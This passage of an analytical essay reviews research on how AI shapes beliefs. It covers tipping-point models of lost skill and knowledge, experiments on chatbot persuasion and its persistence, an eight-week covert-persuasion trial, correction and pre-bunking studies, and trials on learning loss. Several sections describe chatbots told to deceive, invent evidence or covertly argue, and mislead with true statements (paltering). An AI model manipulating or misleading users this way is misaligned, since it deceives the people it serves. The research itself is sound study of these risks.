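In one simulation, conditions changed suddenly and drastically. Users under weak influence from their assistants (0.1 on the model's scale) recovered quickly. Those under strong influence (0.5) were still badly adapted when the simulation ended 120 steps later, but the equations imply that they would have recovered eventually if conditions had then stayed the same. With the paper's default settings, the remaining gap shrinks by nearly two-thirds about every 20 steps without an assistant, every 46 steps under weak influence, and every 128 steps under strong influence. If conditions kept changing,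 users would never quite catch up, but they would still get closer if their assistants' influence declined.

These equations also fix the strength of the assistant's influence. Heavy use affects how well people do but doesn't make the assistant more influential, so the model leaves out one way a trust trap might become permanent. An extension adds institutions that adapt to people's values, and the institutions then change more slowly too. This is closer to damaging a society's ability to correct itself, although here too, weaker influence would speed up change again.

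Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant could reduce its influence when its user's values no longer suit her surroundings. The assistant would need some way to measure this fit, which they simply assume it has. They also treat social change as something people should adapt to, though they acknowledge that an attachment to old values might protect people if, for instance, society began to abandon human rights.

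### A toy model of a point of no return

In all three of these models, people recover if someone removes or sufficiently weakens the AI's influence. A point of no return requires that beliefs can settle into either of two states under the same conditions, depending on their history. A toy model can illustrate how this might happen, but its equation and numbers do not come from data.

Let x be the share of people who can check claims for themselves, and let u be the rate at which those people lose the skill because they rely on AI. The share changes at the rate

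x(x(1 − x) − u)

This multiplies out to x²(1 − x) − ux. The first term is the growth in the skill as people who lack it learn from people who have it. It contains x² because a learner in this imaginary society needs both a teacher and someone else who takes checking seriously. The second term, ux, is the loss from reliance.

At u = 0.16, growth and loss balance when the share x is 0.8 or 0.2, since 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the share starts above 0.2, it moves to 0.8. If it starts below 0.2, too few people are left to pass on the skill, and the share falls towards zero.

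Suppose the share is at 0.8 when more capable assistants arrive and raise u to 0.3. The share starts to fall and would eventually reach zero, because x(1 − x) is never more than 0.25. The government then persuades people to cut their reliance back to the old level of 0.16. If it succeeds while the share is still above 0.2, say at 0.25, the share climbs back to 0.8, but if the share has already dropped to 0.15, it keeps falling. The second case is an example of hysteresis, because reliance has returned to its earlier level but the skill has not. Nothing dramatic happens as the share passes 0.2, so the government might not know that it had acted too late.

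A late remedy can still work if it is stronger. If the share of people with the skill is 0.15, the government would have to reduce reliance, u, to below about 0.13. If the share is 0.05, u would have to fall below about 0.05. At u = 0.16, a steady inflow of skilled people from abroad equal to 0.8% of the population per unit of time would also be enough to rebuild the skill from nothing. So the loss is irreversible only if nobody can reduce reliance far enough and too few skilled people arrive from abroad.

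The point of no return also depends on the x² term. If a single teacher were enough, growth would be x(1 − x), and even a very small number of skilled people could restore the share to 0.84 at u = 0.16. Whether a real skill can recover therefore depends largely on whether a few isolated people can maintain and teach it, or whether it survives only where many others practise it.

### Knowledge collapse

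Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, derive a similar tipping point from people's economic choices. Their model involves no deception, and the AI's advice can be excellent. People need both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of their own situation, such as a patient's symptoms. When they work to learn about their own situation, they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. For example, a programmer who fixes a fault in her own system might post the solution for others.

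Accurate personal advice from an AI gives people less reason to make the effort to learn. Each person is better off at first, but people contribute less to general knowledge, and old knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. Once general knowledge declines, learning about one's own situation also becomes less useful, so people make even less effort.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which economists call its elasticity. The critical value in the model is 4, at which halving the reward cuts effort to a sixteenth. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI reduces general knowledge, but a society with any knowledge left always returns to the same positive level. If it is above 4, there can be a tipping point in the level of knowledge, below which a society eventually loses all of it and above which it keeps a high level. More accurate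 AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, knowledge collapses no matter how much the society starts with. Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off than having no AI.

No one knows whether real elasticities are this high, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, objects that this pivotal number has not been measured. Cutting effort to a sixteenth seems extreme for an occupation such as medicine, where, as Acemoglu and colleagues note, professional standards guarantee a minimum of training. It might be more realistic for skills people learn voluntarily, perhaps including how to check a news story.

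Total collapse also requires that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge, and that AI produces no general knowledge. The critique challenges the second assumption, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing new proteins. In an extension of their model where AI produces some general knowledge, they find that some remains in the lower state, so a society could still get stuck at a low level of knowledge without losing all of it.

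Each generation in the model also consists of identical people who make one decision about effort and are then replaced. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that letting generations overlap would change the main results about stability. People who learned before the AI arrived could presumably keep teaching for decades, which would at least give a society more time to notice the decline.

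The proposed remedy depends on timing, as in the toy model. A summary from the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to let knowledge recover above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. A cap alone could fail if knowledge had already fallen too far. The moratorium would lower the tipping point, but it would still fail if knowledge were below the level needed to recover without AI.

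*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this remedy politically infeasible, and voters seem unlikely to accept deliberately worse medical advice for the sake of future knowledge. The paper argues instead for better ways to pool knowledge that people have validated. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that, in their model, better pooling lowers the tipping point and always makes people better off.

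## Experiments on how strongly and how long AI persuades

Whether real people's beliefs could lock in depends partly on how far AI shifts them and how quickly they shift back. Experiments give rough estimates of both, at least over short periods. In most of them, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk by text with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. The researchers compare them with a control group that had no such conversation. An effect of 10 points means that their average rating ended up 10 points further in the chatbot's direction than the control group's. That average could reflect a small shift in everyone or a large shift in a few people.

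### What a single conversation can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views about 3 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, which made conversation 41% more persuasive. With the larger GPT-4.5, conversation was 52% more persuasive.

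The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less effective than that simple instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, though eight strategies are too few to measure this relationship precisely.

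The facts that models cited did not have to be true to persuade people, and the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España points out that this doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. But it gives some reason to doubt that truth has a large built-in advantage, since a developer who trains a model to persuade may get more false claims as a side effect.

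Giving the models personal information added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. However, they had only people's initial opinions and reasons and, in some versions, details such as age and party. An AI companion that has talked with someone every evening for three years would know far more, and might use it better. Model size mattered less than later training. Ten times as much computing power predicted a gain of 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart.

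*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change opinions about well-known politicians before national elections in three countries. Such opinions ought to be harder to shift than opinions about policies. More than 2,000 Americans explained their preferences in writing, and a chatbot that had read their explanations then argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, chosen at random. According to Smithsonian Magazine, about six minutes of conversation moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Harris, and Harris supporters a little over 2 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the effects were about 10 points. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that roughly one respondent in 10 in those two countries, and one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they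 would vote.

These effects are small compared with most people's loyalty to a party but large by the standards of political advertising. Myers and Rosenbluth report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that one of them was about four times as large as the effect of television advertisements in recent American presidential elections. In two experiments with 19,145 people and seven newer models, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found that AI outperformed standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

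Comparing AI with advertisements or untrained people is a weak test of how persuasive it is. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI was on average only about as persuasive as humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against much better persuaders. These were 56 elite debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, prepared for about eight paid hours, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for random members of the public and about 13 for the AI. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between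 24% and 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

The AI seems to have won largely because it writes fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions studying how it had beaten them. This result is stronger evidence that information matters than the correlation across eight strategies is, because the researchers directly changed how much the AI could write. But longer conversations are not always more persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested AI conversations with people who believed conspiracy theories and found that halving the length of the conversation made no detectable difference, whereas forbidding evidence and reasoned argument clearly weakened the effect.

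In a further experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI and professional canvassers ask people for real donations to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective. The canvassers had to work by text, which may have suited them less than canvassing in person.

Persuading people to act may not work the same way as changing their opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI asked each person to sign one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of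 the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

Persuasion can be harder to reverse when people act on it, because their actions can outlast the opinions behind them. Someone who signs a petition may be indifferent to the cause a month later, but the organisation still has the signature. The same would be true of a vote.

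### What remains a month later

The best evidence on how long changes of opinion last comes from follow-up surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after the first of the 2025 experiments on British political issues and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. David Rand, a senior author on both that paper and the study of voters, told AFP in a report carried by Vanguard that in the United States about a third of the effect remained after a month. (He put the British figure at "around half", somewhat higher than the paper did.) So a shift of 10 points became about 4, and the shift of almost 4 points among Trump supporters presumably became little more than 1.

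Rand also remarked that social scientists relatively rarely find any effect after a month. An advertiser would consider it a good result if a third of the effect remained. As evidence for irreversible harm, the result is ambiguous, because most of the change disappeared without anyone trying to correct it, and these surveys don't show what happened to the rest.

Longer follow-ups are scarce. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a study from the University of Waterloo, measured attitudes to free trade and legal kidney markets one, seven and eighteen weeks after people talked with GPT-3.5, a much older model. Every type of argument changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained after a week, but later only arguments told as stories still had an effect. If that result holds for newer models, the facts that persuade people at first may not be what influences them years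 later. But this is one study of two unusual topics, so it is mainly a reason to run longer experiments.

### Lasting effects and renewed effects

Step 2 of the argument for prevention allows for either a lasting effect, which persists by itself, or a renewed one, which fades unless the AI keeps restoring it. Surveys taken while people regularly use the AI could give the same results in both cases.

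A simple calculation shows how much depends on the difference. The numbers are an illustration based loosely on the experiments, and nobody has observed the later months. Suppose a conversation moves someone 10 points, 40% of the effect remains a month later, and the person has another such conversation every month. Just before the second conversation 4 points remain, so just after it the total is 14. A month later 40% of that is left, which is 5.6, and the third conversation brings the total to 15.6. The gains shrink each time because there is more to lose. The total levels off where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain, at

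10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

If the conversations stop, 6.7 points remain after one month, 2.7 after two and about 1 after three. This is a renewed effect.

The calculation assumes that the effect keeps shrinking at the same rate. But the 40% that remains after a month might never fade, because some people stay persuaded or some reasons stay convincing. In that case, each conversation would have a permanent effect of 4 points.

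| | Effect keeps fading by 60% a month | 40% of each effect stays for good |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 conversation | 10 | 10 |
| After 2 conversations | 14 | 14 |
| After 6 conversations | 16.6 | 30 |
| After 12 conversations | 16.7 | 54 |
| One year after the last of 12 | 0 | 48 |

The two columns are the same for the first two conversations, so a single follow-up after a month can't distinguish them. The true values are probably somewhere in between. People's ratings also can't go past the end of a 100-point scale, and the tenth conversation about rent control would surely move them less than the first. Both columns may therefore be too high, but an effect that lasts would still produce a different result from one that vanishes.

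Much weaker persuasion can achieve the same if contact is frequent. If the effect fades by 60% a month, a nudge of half a point every day also levels off at nearly 17 points. This worries people about agents in daily use, since half a point is too small for a user to notice. The calculation doesn't establish whether assistants can shift views even that much in ordinary conversation.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

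All of the experiments on single conversations put people into an exchange that existed in order to persuade them, and usually paid them to take part. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to daily use. The study was preregistered, which means that its plan was on record in advance. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

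- a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, for eight weeks
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's attitudes vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

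The covert effect may not differ from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a standard error of about 0.04. Taking people's earlier views into account would make the estimate more precise. Even without this adjustment, the top of the range from this rough calculation is about 0.12, only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

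The size of the gap can be explained by an old distinction in political science between receiving a message and accepting it, which Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) use in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. An experiment with an arranged conversation almost guarantees that participants receive the message, so it mostly measures whether they accept it. The covert chatbot had to wait for its user to mention the policy, and most people probably want help with an email or a recipe far more often than they want to discuss economics. When a user did mention it, the chatbot also had to fit its case into an answer about something else, which leaves little room for the large number of facts that seems to make AI persuasive.

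It matters which of these obstacles reduced the effect more. If only one user in ten mentioned the policy, an average effect of 0.034 would be consistent with an effect of 0.34 among those who did, almost as large as the open conversation's. An agent that could raise the topic itself might then be much more influential. If most users mentioned the policy often, the covert arguments must have been weak, and more opportunities would not help much. Timing could also explain part of the gap, since any effect from the first weeks had time to fade before the end.

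The evidence is mixed on whether secrecy helps a chatbot persuade people, who can't guard against an attempt they don't know about. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and their belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by about 9 points. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a preregistered experiment in the United Kingdom, found that disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. In an experiment with politically biased chatbots that PsyPost describes, about half of the people who used one recognised the bias, but the chatbot influenced them just as much as it influenced the rest. Secrecy may give an AI some advantage, but apparently not enough to make up for having fewer chances to argue.

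Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This seems right for campaigns trying to reach voters who would rather not talk about politics. Simon (2026) similarly warns in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the ability to persuade may not lead to real-world influence.

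The conclusion is weaker for people who seek out the conversation. Someone who asks her assistant how to vote on a pension law and then questions it for ten minutes is in much the same position as a participant in the open condition. The experiment also covered only one policy, on which people already had a view. An assistant could have more influence on topics where its users have no opinion yet, and a slant across hundreds of topics might noticeably change their outlook even if their view on each one moved very little. The experiment neither confirms nor rules out these effects.

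How much the covert effect would have grown in a longer study depends on how quickly it fades. If it faded by 60% a month, as in the illustration, it would already have reached about four-fifths of its eventual size after eight weeks, and it would level off at around 0.04 standard deviations. If it never faded and the pressure stayed constant, it would reach about 0.22 after a year, still less than the effect of one open conversation, and about 1.1 after five years, which would be a very large change. The second possibility seems unlikely given how quickly the effects of single conversations fade, but an eight-week study can't rule it out.

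### Years of use and whole populations

None of these experiments tests years of exposure or, what may be more serious, a population in which everyone uses the same agents. In each experiment, a persuaded person went back to friends, colleagues and newspapers that the chatbot had not influenced. Some of the fading may have happened because these people contradicted the chatbot or took the old view for granted. If they had all been talking to the same chatbot, they might have repeated its arguments instead. In the social network model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, this kind of repetition made the final change in opinion several times as large as the initial one.

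Persuasion could also prove weaker in a longer and wider experiment. People might get bored with an assistant's arguments or learn to discount them, and they might hear opposing arguments from a rival assistant. Participants in most of these experiments heard from one persuader and no opponent, which is unusual in politics.

The experiments also measured people's opinions and actions, but not whether people could still check what the AI told them. The effect sizes therefore give evidence about steps 1 and 2 but hardly any about step 3.

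Testing the wider claim directly would mean giving different assistants to whole towns or schools, rather than to individuals, and following them for years. That would be expensive, and hard to justify ethically if one of the assistants was meant to mislead people. It would also be hard to find a comparison town where people did not already use an assistant.

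## Experiments on undoing what an AI has made people believe

Much of a chatbot's effect on political opinions fades within a month, even if nobody corrects it. A deliberate correction tests more directly whether people can recover. The four studies in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) included such a correction and involved 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could take part. A chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

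### Correcting a belief that is minutes old

In the first study, participants typically talked for about five minutes with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed and permission to invent evidence. Belief in the theory started at an average of 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between the two changes was not statistically significant, so truth had no clear advantage on average. However, very large changes were more common among those who heard the case against the theory, 16% of whom moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

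The researchers then told everyone who had heard the case for the theory that the AI had probably given them false claims, and asked them to confirm that they understood. Next, a fresh copy of GPT-4o read the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead, and rebutted the false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

The second study used the ordinary GPT-4o, whose safeguards made little difference. Belief rose by 11.9 points, and the correction then cut it by 15.4. One participant began with 49% confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The chatbot raised this to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%.

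If people end up believing the theory less than they did at the start, that meets only a lenient standard for full recovery, because the correction may also have given them new evidence against the theory. A stricter standard is to compare them with people who heard only the case against it.

| Change in belief since the start | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| After the AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
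| After the correction that followed | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| After the AI argued against the theory instead | −12.1 | −12.9 |

By this standard, the people who had heard the false case still believed the theory about 6 points more in the first study and 10 points more in the second. The correcting chatbot's task may explain part of the gap, since that chatbot had to rebut particular claims while the other could make the strongest case against the theory. But we would also expect this gap if some of the false case's effect remained after the correction.

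The misleading chatbot also increased people's trust in AI. In the first study, trust rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for the theory and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against it. In a pooled analysis of all four studies, trust was slightly higher after the case against, so it is unclear which case increases trust more. The researchers measured trust before the correction, so these figures don't show how much people trusted AI once they knew about the deception.

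Rising trust could start a loop in which each conversation makes the next more persuasive, because people who trusted AI more also moved further in whichever direction the chatbot pushed them. But the loop looks weak. The rise of 0.52 is about a third of a standard deviation, and Costello and colleagues associate a full standard deviation of trust with a 5.4-point larger difference between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it. One misleading conversation would therefore add less than 2 points to that difference, even if higher trust were the cause. People who used AI often also moved less.

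The fourth study used newer models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, and the correction again reversed the effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

Participants in this study also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After it argued for a theory, that share rose by only 4 to 9 points with the three models that followed their instructions, and none of these increases was statistically significant. If people behave this way on real platforms, they will pass on corrections more readily than falsehoods, which would weaken the amplification seen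 in models of social networks.

### What the correction relied on

The correction in these studies had four advantages:

- an honest corrector, which also knew exactly what the other chatbot had said
- a person willing to listen, who had been unsure from the start
- an admission that the deception had happened
- almost no delay.

A society in epistemic capture might have no honest source to correct its false beliefs. But in the first two studies, the corrector and the misleading chatbot were both versions of GPT-4o, so sources with a common origin can sometimes correct each other. This was possible because the falsehoods came from the chatbot's instructions, and the same model could identify them when given honest instructions. A second copy would probably repeat an error that came from the training data. A captured society might therefore be able to use its AI systems to undo a deliberate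 campaign to mislead it, but not to find a mistake that all those systems share.

An admission seems hardest to obtain. The researchers knew about the deception because they had arranged it. But if nobody checks an assistant's advice about loans, nobody knows there is anything to admit, and a company that found out might keep quiet. Without an admission, people would have to decide which of two chatbots to believe. Every participant who heard a false case also received the admission, so the studies can't show how much of the 19.2 points was due to the admission.

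An error that nobody knows about also lasts longer than the few minutes for which the participants had held their stronger beliefs. They had not defended those beliefs to friends or voted based on them. They gave their last rating in the same session, so it is unclear whether the correction lasted.

### Firm beliefs and the traces of corrected ones

People who are willing to listen may be easier to correct, since evidence can change even firm beliefs. The 2,193 participants in *Just the Facts* chose conspiracy theories they found convincing, and on average rated their confidence at about 81 out of 100. Talking with an AI that argued against the theory lowered belief by 10.9 points in one experiment. In the other, it lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for a conversation about an unrelated subject. Belief fell even among people with the strongest convictions, and it fell by about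 7 points among the quarter of participants whose friends and family were most likely to share the belief.

The correction also didn't depend on conversation or strong trust in AI. A single message tailored to the person kept an estimated 79% of the effect. In a pooled analysis that included two earlier experiments, people with low trust in AI still moved by nearly 11 points. *Just the Facts* suggests that humans might do about as well if they could supply comparable evidence. If so, a society that distrusted its AI systems could still correct mistaken beliefs, as long as someone had kept the evidence and knew how to use it.

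However, most believers still believed after the conversation. Even in the experiment with the larger effect, average belief afterwards was 66, and only 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it.

Older research on misinformation gives more reason for caution. A falsehood can keep affecting people's reasoning after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the "continued-influence effect". In a typical experiment, participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws this. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a correction?* reviews such experiments and reports that people usually rely less on the false cause after the correction, but often still rely on it more than people who never read about it. According to *Comparing the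 use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, this can happen even when people demonstrably remember the correction.

The influence that misinformation retains after a correction is small on average. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and estimated this remaining influence as a correlation of −0.05, where 0 would mean the correction had removed the effect entirely. This equals a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, and it was only just statistically significant.

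Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when they were delayed, when people had met the falsehood repeatedly, and when the falsehood came from a credible source. All three conditions would apply to an error that a trusted AI assistant had repeated for years. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the falsehood, but the assistant or its developer would first have to detect the error.

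Laboratory results may also overstate how well corrections work elsewhere. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined 65 tests of corrections and found a moderate average effect, a correlation of 0.35. The correlation was 0.48 (about 1.1 standard deviations) for misinformation that researchers had made up, but only 0.14 (about 0.3 standard deviations) for real-world misinformation and 0.15 for politics. The beliefs that Costello and colleagues corrected fall between the made-up and real-world cases, because the theories came from the real world but the chatbot had added the extra confidence a few minutes earlier. A belief that an assistant had encouraged for years would probably shift by less than the 19.2 points they found.

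Researchers still dispute some of these averages. In a December 2025 exchange in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Butler and colleagues argued that corrections of science misinformation are effective, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) replied in defense of their own meta-analysis.

### Protecting people beforehand

Preventing false beliefs avoids one of the main difficulties with correcting them, which is that someone first has to notice that people hold them. In their third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, 5.9% of its claims were clearly false, compared with 22.8% for the same model in the second study. Belief rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. The model's arguments against the theories remained about as persuasive as before.

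Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory at all. In many of these, it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But in the other conversations, it often misled people with true statements, a practice called paltering. It picked out suggestive facts, left out context, or placed two true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion. Even in the first two studies, where the model was free to lie, the most accurate quarter of the misleading conversations raised belief by about 11 points.

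Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, could be harder to undo than lying. The corrector's task was to find and rebut false claims, so it would have little to do in a conversation that contained none. The instruction also protects people only if whoever controls the model chooses to include it, and it can't prevent errors that the model treats as true.

Another approach, called pre-bunking, prepares people for a particular falsehood by showing them a weakened version of it along with the facts. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, tested this on 4,293 registered American voters before the 2024 election. Each participant read a persuasive article promoting one of five false rumours, for example about voter fraud or hacked voting systems. Before that, some read an AI-written article answering the rumour, while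 others read one about remote work. The AI's articles worked as well without further human review as with it, although experts had first refined the instructions and supplied official information about election security.

Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 10 without pre-bunking and fell slightly with it. According to a summary by Washington University in St. Louis, where Sinclair works, the difference between the groups was 0.55 points immediately and 0.17 a week later. By then, a small gain in confidence that officials would count votes accurately had disappeared.

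The difference may have shrunk because most of the protection wore off in a week, or because the unprotected group started to forget the misleading article. To tell which, researchers would have to show both groups the rumour again after a week. If the protection does wear off, people would need regular boosters, and someone would have to keep producing them for each new rumour.

Pre-bunking also requires somebody to know which falsehood is coming. Labels are more general, since they only tell readers that an AI wrote a text. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,601 Americans, who read AI-written messages about policies such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The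 messages moved support by an average of 9.7 points. The effect differed by about 0.1 points between readers who saw the AI label and those who saw no label, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

The labels failed even though 92% of the people who saw one believed it. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI, and the messages were accurate because the researchers had corrected any factual errors. Labels seem to help more with pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense, because a photograph is worthless as evidence if it is fake, but an argument can be good no matter who wrote it.

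Warning people that a chatbot might be set up to persuade them may do more than telling them that an AI wrote the message. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that developers and others can instruct chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots' answers may emphasise one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this short warning cut the change in political attitudes by about 48%. That was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots had not moved people far in the larger experiment. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection.

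The paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Participants read the warning just before a single conversation, and someone who saw it every day might soon stop reading it. Orchinik and Rand also leave open whether the warning would weaken accurate persuasion, such as an AI's correction of a false belief.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a different warning in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. In two experiments with a total of 1,223 people, most participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of cutting taxes for the rich. Some of them first read an explanation of how AI systems pick up human biases and make things up. This lowered their trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Orchinik and Rand's warning, by contrast, reduced persuasion without significantly lowering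 trust. The wording may explain the difference, since Spearing and colleagues warned mainly about errors, and Orchinik and Rand about attempts to persuade. The groups in Spearing and colleagues' first experiment were also small, with about 100 people each, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no significant effect either. A correction after the article reduced the article's influence, but only people who received both the warning and the correction reasoned as though they had never read the article.

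## Studies of whether AI use weakens independent judgement

A correction or warning only helps people who are able and willing to evaluate it. According to step 3 of the argument for prevention, AI use weakens a society's capacity to correct its errors, which depends partly on individual skill. Researchers usually test for an effect on skill by letting people work with an AI, taking it away, and comparing them with people who worked without it. Most of the tasks come from school, programming or medicine, so the results apply to checking news or political claims only by analogy.

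People may do badly without the AI because they never learned the skill, learned it but let it fade, or can still do the work but no longer want to make the effort. The chance of recovery is different in each case. In the imaginary health ministry that stopped reading clinical trials, the forty reviewers let their skill fade, and their successors never learned it.

### Learning less when the AI gives the answers

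*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Some classes practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes.

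Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the book group on the practice problems but 17% worse in the exam. The exam was hard, so the 17% reflects a fairly small difference in points. The book group averaged 32 out of 100, and the plain chatbot group averaged about 5 points less, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, examines the cause. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the chatbot answered it correctly only 51% of the time. The chatbot's mistakes seem to have done less harm than pupils' use of it as a "crutch", which let them skip the practice they needed. The pupils didn't think they had learned any less, and people who don't know about a gap have no reason to close it. The trial's main weakness is that each exam came in the same session as the practice, so nobody knows whether the gap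 lasted until the end of the year.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a larger gap among adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used before. Half could ask GPT-4o for help, and it could write the whole solution. On a quiz taken straight afterwards without AI, this half scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. (Shen and Tamkin report the difference as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) The programmers with AI had not finished the tasks significantly faster either.

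The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. People would need this skill to check an AI's work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught them how the library worked.

How people used the AI also seems to have mattered. Programmers who asked it only about concepts, or who asked it to explain the code it wrote, averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz. Those who handed over the coding or kept asking the AI to fix it averaged between 24% and 39%. But each of these groups had only two to seven members. The programmers also chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may have asked better questions because they were keener to learn. The task lasted only an hour and used an unfamiliar library, so it is a poor guide to what happens over a career.

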